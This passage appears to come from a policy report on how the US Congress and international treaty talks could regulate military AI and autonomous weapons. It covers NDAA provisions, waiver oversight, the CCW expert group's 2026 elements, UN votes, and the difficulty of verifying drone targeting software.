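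The records would help mainly after a mistake. During the war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, had relied on old information, because the school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If he is right, an officer with full power to stop the strike would still have seen a valid target on the screen. Good records would let investigators find the outdated entry quickly. To prevent the attack, the department would have needed a rule on how recently someone must have checked the data.

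The bill would also put the directive's senior reviews into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the bill would not do so. It would allow autonomous weapons, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. It would therefore not fully enact either of Anthropic's two exceptions.

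Even so, the law would narrow what every "any lawful use" contract permits. If a statute required the senior review, skipping it without legal permission would be unlawful, so the contract would not cover the use. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board also could not waive the review.

The Senate text does not address whether the deputy secretary would keep the waiver for urgent military need, according to *The NDAA*, a LawAI commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026). The department could argue that a law adopting the existing process also adopts its waiver. An opponent could reply that officials may waive a statute only if Congress lets them.

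### The House version

The House committee's version leaves more to the department, which would have a year after enactment to update its policy on autonomous weapons, compared with 90 days in Trump's June memorandum. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

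That last requirement is more concrete than "ultimate human responsibility" because it would give investigators a person's name. But the Senate version sets a minimum that the department could not lower, while the House version would leave officials to write most of the substance.

### How the bill stalled

The Senate committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it despite his own amendment, citing the bill's cost and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran in defiance of Congress. On 14 July, a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed by 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, says Democrats blocked the bill to protest against the war, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support the AI provisions have. According to BillTrack50 (2026), on 23 July senators withdrew a motion to take up the bill. LegiScan's *US SB4784*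 (2026) lists another motion on 27 July, but it did not lead to debate.

The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. By mid-November, staff of the two committees were negotiating a compromise, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The final NDAA text was still unsettled at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to add limits on chip exports to China. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about support for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. A year earlier, negotiators had released their text on 7 December (Washington Examiner, *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions*, 2025). Both versions expire if Congress does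 not enact a bill by 3 January 2027.

### What the new majority could change

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees on 3 January. Much of the Senate wording came from a bill by Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee. A new bill could therefore start from his text, perhaps with stronger rules on surveillance.

But a majority alone cannot enact the bill. Democrats and their allies will hold 56 Senate seats, so they will need at least four Republicans to end debate. If Trump vetoes the bill, Congress will need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats have at least 259 House seats. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence act at the end of his first term, with many Republican votes. The Republicans' acceptance of the Senate wording in June may therefore matter more than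 the change of majority.

Congress can conduct oversight without the president's signature. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants more public testimony from senior officials and an inquiry into contracts with private companies. As chair, he could ask how many autonomous weapons the Pentagon has reviewed and demand the unredacted terms of its AI agreements.

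The administration may resist congressional oversight. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests. A supplier that wants to keep its contracts will probably hesitate to volunteer information.

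### What Congress already requires

Earlier defence acts mostly require the department to tell Congress what it is doing. Basumallik and colleagues trace three steps on Directive 3000.09:

| Act | What the defence committees receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | A briefing on any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025 | A report on lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved or deployed, including those with waivers | Every year until the end of 2029 |
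| Fiscal 2026 | A written notice of each waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

Under the third duty, the act does not require a second notice if the deputy secretary waives the review of a drone for six months and then extends the waiver for two years. Basumallik and colleagues warn that an old waiver may not appear in the annual reports either. They suggest requiring a notice of every extension and regular updates on waivers without an end date. The duty also covers only this directive, so it does not require the department to report waivers of other testing rules.

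Congress has set a few other limits. The fiscal 2025 act made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This is weaker than the ban in the Senate bill because it doesn't prohibit a particular use. The fiscal 2026 act bans the government from using certain foreign AI products, including DeepSeek. It also requires a committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI, including safeguards for human decision-making, by 31 January 2027, but gives the committee no staff or budget of its own.

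### Testers, inspectors and withheld money

The Senate bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The office is separate from the programmes it tests, so it has less reason to excuse their failures. But the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, which would force it to test fewer systems or rely more on trials run by the services and suppliers.

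A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee would create a central register of test facilities, including university and commercial ones, and allow new regional test hubs. Both measures would add testing capacity, although a commercial site that depends on defence companies for its income is less independent than the test office.

An inspector general, who investigates a department from within and also reports to Congress, can examine classified records that journalists never see. Inspectors could check a sample of waivers to see whether the urgent need was real, but they can only make recommendations. The Senate bill includes a section on implementing the Pentagon inspector's advice about the welfare of military dogs, which suggests that it can take pressure from Congress to get recommendations adopted. Inspectors' independence is also limited, since Trump dismissed the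 Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

Publishing waiver counts would be easy. The notices to Congress must be unclassified, with any secret details in an annex, so the committees could probably release a yearly total without identifying a weapon. They should also release the number of completed reviews. Three waivers alongside 60 reviews would suggest that waivers are an emergency procedure, but if there were only one review, the same count would suggest that reviews have become optional.

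All these tools depend on the department's cooperation. War on the Rocks reports that the administration has refused to follow some directions in the fiscal 2026 act and has claimed that Congress lacks the authority to limit its power. When the administration refuses, Congress has to use its control of money, its investigations or, in extreme cases, impeachment.

*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) points to the many travel restrictions in the Senate bill. One section would withhold a quarter of the travel budget of the defence secretary's office until he submits seven items, including a report on cyber cooperation that was due in December 2024 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). A department that is 18 months late with that report could also be late with notices about autonomous weapons.

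### Contract terms and buying rules

Congress can also write contract terms itself. Under the Senate bill, suppliers of AI and cloud services could not train commercial products on government data without the department's permission. They would have to certify that they comply, and could face fines or lose their contracts if they did not. The department would have to hold a competition for each purchase and make it easy to move data and models between suppliers.

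These terms protect the buyer and do not restrict how it may use a model. They could even weaken suppliers' limits, because a department that can easily switch models has less reason to accept a supplier's conditions.

The bill also treats exceptions inconsistently. An acquisition executive could exempt a project from the data terms on national security grounds and would only have to inform the Pentagon's AI office. An exception to a separate rule on disclosing software vulnerabilities would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress in writing that the purchase was in the national interest. The second procedure is a better model for limits that protect civilians, because it requires a senior official to report to a body outside the Pentagon.

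Governments can use their buying power to raise suppliers' standards. The fiscal 2026 act ordered the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI contractors, covering risks such as poisoned training data and theft by insiders. The Senate bill would also require large AI contractors to report security incidents, and the department would have to pass those reports on to Congress within seven days.

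California does something similar for civilian services. In 2023, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new rules for buying generative AI. The state's 2024 guidelines tell agencies to assess risks and test models before adopting them, and bidders must disclose generative AI in their products. A company that prepares this information for California can give it to other buyers at little extra cost. But purchasing rules bind only companies that want the contract, and the state does not control the version of a model that the same company builds for the Pentagon.

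### Secrecy, delay and laws that age

Defence officials can object that public limits help an enemy. If the law required every drone to abandon its attack after losing its link, an opponent would know that jamming works. This is a good reason to keep some technical settings secret, but not the name of the approving official or the number of waivers. The classified annex already lets the department explain sensitive cases to Congress.

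Delay is a stronger objection. A notice sent within 30 days of a waiver delays nothing, but a statutory review can cause delay, and passing a law takes much longer than issuing a memorandum. Congress could keep an emergency waiver in the law, with an expiry date and a notice for every extension. It has already told the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security benefits when it writes rules for contractors. Hegseth's January strategy had largely decided that question beforehand, in favour of speed.

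Laws on AI can also become outdated quickly. The fiscal 2026 act leaves the standards for assessing models to the department, which can update them. But the standards are not due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, while developers release new models several times a year. A system is "major" if it has at least 500 users a year, so the deadline would not apply to a targeting tool used by 200 analysts, however many strikes it influenced.

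Basumallik and colleagues propose a sunset clause, under which detailed rules on autonomous weapons would expire after one or two years unless Congress renewed them. This would force members to correct mistakes, but a deadlock in Congress could also cause the rules to lapse. If they had been due for renewal in 2026, the dispute over the war with Iran could have ended them even if no one had voted against them. Congress could reduce that risk by letting only the technical details expire and keeping the senior review, the nuclear ban and the duty to report waivers in force until it repeals them.

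## Treaty talks and other agreements between states

Congress can limit only the American armed forces, but a treaty could also limit the rivals that a buyer fears. Since 2014, states have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine. The parties regulate each kind of weapon in a separate protocol, which binds only the states that join it.

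### The consensus rule

The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. The same rule applies to the Group of Governmental Experts, which the parties set up in 2016 after three years of informal meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under its terms, as recorded by the United Nations (2022), the group "shall conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".

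In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners accuse some states of "weaponizing" the group's consensus rule to prevent progress. But the rule also keeps the states that build the weapons in the talks. In a 2024 submission, the United States praised the group because its delegations routinely include people with military, technical and legal experience. However, the rule limits the group's texts to what the most reluctant government will accept.

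In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). They did not specify whether the instrument would be a treaty or only guidance. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its elements on 4 September 2026.

### What the experts would ban and regulate

The most detailed public version is the December 2025 draft of the *Rolling text* from the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems). It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, even if a person set the target's general description beforehand.

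The draft would ban the use of any such weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, a rule that mostly repeats existing law. It would also ban use when nobody can anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. Under the draft, states should not buy or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures.

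Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft explains this phrase through a list of measures:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Commanders limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a person, including by learning during use.
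- Someone can switch it off in time, or it disables or destroys itself.
- It stays inside a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

This list is more useful to an engineer than the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", because a tester can check whether a drone stays inside its perimeter.

The group weakened the text before adopting it. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript of a September meeting. The Red Cross said the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was left out of the final version, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference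 documents.

The adopted text keeps human command, limits on the scale and area of an operation, and a means of stopping the weapon where feasible. It also excludes any attack in which the person planning or carrying it out chooses the specific target and timing.

That exclusion matters a great deal in Ukraine. The elements would not apply when a pilot locks a drone onto one lorry 500 metres away, because the pilot has chosen the target and the moment, but they would apply to a drone that searches a stretch of road for any lorry. A drone that loses sight of its lorry under some trees and picks up a similar one is a harder case, because the pilot chose a specific target but the software may have chosen another.

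China joined the consensus on this definition, although its own 2018 list of five characteristics would have covered far fewer weapons. Other governments made clear that they thought they had conceded little. Türkiye, for example, said in another United Nations transcript that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

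### The review conference of November 2026

The parties took the elements to their five-yearly review conference, which ran in Geneva from 16 November until after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. The parties never adopted an agenda, so they could not formally review how states were applying the existing protocols.

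They endorsed the elements and gave the expert group a new task. The table compares this decision with the proposals they had received, as 日本時事新聞 describes them.

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 in 2027 |
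| Another proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 a year |
| The decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 a year |

The decision requires the group to write an instrument by consensus, though it does not use the word "negotiate". The instrument must set out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should carry it out. The group's report must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

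Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. The outcome goes further than the 2023 mandate, which required only elements. But the recommendation on legal force also needs consensus, so any government that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

### What the governments want

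**The United States** argued in a working paper of 4 November that a non-binding text is best because states could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also claimed that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision is fair, since a protocol written around today's sensors could soon be out of date. But a government can drop a non-binding text as quickly as it can revise one, as Trump did when he withdrew Biden's 2024 memorandum by issuing his own.

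**Russia** sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Its delegate said in September that existing law fully applies, that autonomous weapons have big advantages under that law, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control.

Israel opposed the push for binding rules, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency. Israel has long argued in the talks that the existing law of war is enough and that autonomy can make attacks more precise.

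**China** told the September meeting that it supports continuing to develop rules within the convention, and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. It has avoided committing to either side, supporting a narrowly defined ban but abstaining when the UN voted on negotiations in October.

**Ukraine** has conflicting interests. Its army relies on terminal guidance, but its civilians are threatened by Russian drones that may choose their own targets. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so Ukraine could be bound while Russia was not. In November 2025 Ukraine signed the European Union's *Working paper* (2025), which calls the convention an essential part of the law of war. Ukraine was not among the five states that voted against negotiations in October 2026.

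Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a one-year negotiation. They wanted to settle the remaining disputes in the negotiations themselves rather than in another round of discussion. Austria also fears that differing national interpretations would undermine the law. None of the seven is a leading military power, so they would give up less than the United States or Russia but also have less to offer in a bargain.

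**The International Committee of the Red Cross** wants a treaty with two bans and a set of restrictions. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Software that recognises a soldier may not recognise that he is wounded or surrendering, and so protected by law. Police forces, armed groups and criminals might also acquire such weapons. The other ban would cover weapons whose effects nobody can predict.

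For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is a military object whatever it is doing, but an ordinary bus is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers. A drone that searches alone cannot easily detect whether the bus is carrying them.

This restriction would greatly affect purchases. Under it, a drone could hunt for tanks on its own but not for civilian lorries that an army had borrowed to carry ammunition. That would rule out many targets for Ukraine and Russia, which helps explain why the restriction was no longer in the text by July 2026.

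### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution there. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
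| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Move on to negotiating an instrument |

The full Assembly passed the 2024 resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The United States supported it, but after its change of president it joined the opponents in 2025, and Israel joined them the same year. All five voted no again on 29 October 2026. The wording grew stronger over these years, so the vote counts do not measure support for the same proposal.

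The 163 votes also overstate support for a treaty, because the 2026 resolution calls for negotiations on an instrument and a government can vote for that while hoping for a non-binding one. A better measure is how many states have asked for binding rules or said they were ready to negotiate. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to start from the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. By August 2026 the number was over 70 (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). More than 95 states supported a treaty during the November conference, by the coalition's count in a second Anews article. Support is growing quickly, but almost entirely among states that do not lead in these weapons.

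### The Political Declaration, the summits and the nuclear statement

Governments have also made promises without a treaty. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and issued a revised version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

Under the declaration, states should review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, define each system's uses, test the system for those uses, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's own rules of the time, so the United States had to change little to follow it. The declaration provides for no inspections or penalties. Its advantage over the CCW elements is that it applies to military AI in general, including software that only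 advises a commander.

The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain have produced similar documents with shrinking support. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action in The Hague in February 2023. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts had not invited Russia. About as many states supported a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Only 35 of the 85 states present signed the document at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, and both the United States and China declined.

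The United States refused to sign less than a month after Hegseth issued his strategy on military AI. The summit documents are not binding, so legal obligations cannot explain why a government would refuse to sign them. Hegseth had just told his department that "speed wins" and may not have wanted to endorse the opposite message.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the narrowest promise and arguably the most likely to last, because neither side gains much by handing that decision to software and both would suffer from a mistake. In the race models, these conditions lead to restraint. But the statement covers only the final decision. Either country can still use AI to detect missiles or recommend a response, and a president with six minutes to read such a recommendation may do little more than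 approve it.

### The same drone before and after an update

Arms control usually works by counting physical objects. An inspector can photograph a missile silo or watch workers cut up a bomber. Autonomy is much harder to inspect, because two drones with the same camera, motor and computer may differ only in the software that determines whether a pilot chooses the target or the drone searches for one itself.

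Suppose a treaty allows drones to follow a target that a pilot has chosen but bans them from searching for targets on their own. An army has 10,000 drones, and 100 of them run the banned software. If inspectors examine 100 drones at random, without warning, they have about a 63% chance of finding at least one violation. If the army gets a day's notice, it can reinstall the permitted version on all 100, pass the inspection, and switch back after the inspectors leave. Even if the army doesn't do this, the inspectors learn only what software the drones were running that day.

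The army also has a good reason to refuse such inspections, because an enemy who saw the code that steers a drone through jamming would learn how to jam it better. Removing the hardware would be more reliable, because a drone without a capable computer cannot run recognition software. But drones need much of the same hardware for terminal guidance and navigation, both of which the elements permit.

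Investigators have sometimes found evidence after an attack, such as the list of target types in the Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia. But that drone's computer was unencrypted, and future drones may use encryption that makes such evidence harder to recover.

### Logs, inspections and bans on targets

A log could record who launched a weapon, which target that person chose and when the link failed. Software can seal each entry so that any later change is visible. This would help a great deal with a weapon that returns to base or is still connected. But an attack drone destroys its own log, and it cannot send a copy if jamming has cut it off. The ground station still has a record of the last order, which would at least show whether an operator chose one lorry or a whole road, but the state that fired the weapon holds that record and can refuse to release it. Under the December draft,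 states are asked to investigate their own incidents, and outsiders have no right to check.

Inspectors could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes whenever anyone alters the program. They could then check that a drone runs the approved version without reading its source code. This would work well between governments that already trust each other a little, such as a seller and an allied buyer. It would work less well between enemies because, as with other inspections, an army can load another version within minutes of the check.

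A ban on categories of target is easier to check after an attack than a requirement for human control. An investigator may only need to find "person" in a drone's target list to show that it was built to attack people, whereas proving that no human controlled an attack requires knowing what the operator saw and did. The ICRC's limit to objects that are military by nature is also easier to check, because targeting propane tanks at a petrol station would clearly violate it. Armies could still evade such rules with vague labels, and a drone that attacks a vehicle also kills the people inside. Even so, if the parties can agree on only one new rule, a limit on targets would probably be more useful than another phrase about human judgment.

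States that want a treaty could also leave the CCW. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots named the General Assembly as a possible forum if consensus failed. A majority there could write a stronger text but could not force Russia or the United States to sign it. Russia has already called work in other forums counterproductive. 日本時事新聞 argues against leaving on the grounds that, if China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stay outside a protocol, Japan would accept duties that do not apply to its neighbours' weapons.

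### When earlier bans held

The CCW's own success is its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. By May 2026, 111 states had joined it. The United States and China had both developed lasers that could blind people permanently, but the ban came before any army had used them widely, and there has been no known large-scale use since.

States gave up little military capability by banning blinding lasers. Armies can still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy temporarily, and they have other weapons, such as rifles, for stopping enemy soldiers. The protocol also depends on what a weapon was designed to do, which is often visible in its power and optics. Autonomous targeting would be harder to give up because it is already in use and makes drones far more likely to reach their targets. Its purpose is also harder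 to identify from a weapon's physical features.

The landmine treaty is a closer comparison because armies valued mines. After the CCW's parties failed to agree on a ban in 1996, Canada and other states negotiated one outside the CCW and opened it for signature in 1997. More than 160 states joined, and they have destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty still worked for more than two decades, which is better than critics of a separate forum would predict.

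Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the increased danger from Russia, which had used mines extensively in Ukraine. Ukraine declared in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state at war complete a withdrawal. Dozens of other parties, most of them far from any such threat, stayed in the treaty.

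The withdrawals fit the prediction that buyers loosen limits when a rival looks more dangerous. Each government had to announce its decision, win a vote in parliament and wait six months, while Hegseth could change the Pentagon's rules with a memorandum. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not stop a state that feels threatened from leaving, but leaving would be slower and more public than changing a national rule.

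### What a purchasing office would have to do

These promises become requirements at the purchasing stage, as pointed out in a briefing notice that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published for the March 2026 talks.

Suppose an office buying the drone that searches a road chooses to follow the experts' text, although nothing compels it to. Its specification might limit each drone to five kilometres of road, 15 minutes of searching and one attack, and require the warhead to disarm itself if the drone finds nothing. The office would test the drone against vehicles on the roads where the army plans to use it, train operators not to trust it too readily, and have lawyers review it again whenever an update changed how it chose targets.

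Several of these steps cost money, but the legal review should add no cost for parties to Additional Protocol I, which already requires one. Stop Killer Robots' statement to the March session, *Box IV* (2026), called for the draft's other requirements to become legal duties as well.

The instruments make quite different demands:

| Instrument | Binding | Main demand on a buyer | Decision-support systems |
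|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes, for its parties | A legal review before use | Disputed |
| CCW elements of 2026 | No | Limits on area, time and targets, and a way to stop the weapon | Left out |
| Political Declaration | No | Defined uses, testing and senior oversight | Included |
| US–Chinese nuclear statement | No | A human decides on nuclear use | Advice to that human is allowed |

The third entry in the table is the only one that clearly covers software such as Lavender or Maven, and it is voluntary. Under the CCW elements, a person who picks a name from a machine's list has chosen the target, even if they looked at it for only 20 seconds. A ministry could therefore keep every promise it made in Geneva about autonomous weapons and still buy a system that proposes thousands of targets a day. To cover such purchases, states could require the buyer to state how many cases each analyst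 may review in an hour and to measure how often analysts reject the software's suggestions. Neither figure would reveal much to an enemy. The expert group's next session opens on 1 March 2027, but its mandate covers autonomous weapons, not software that advises people.
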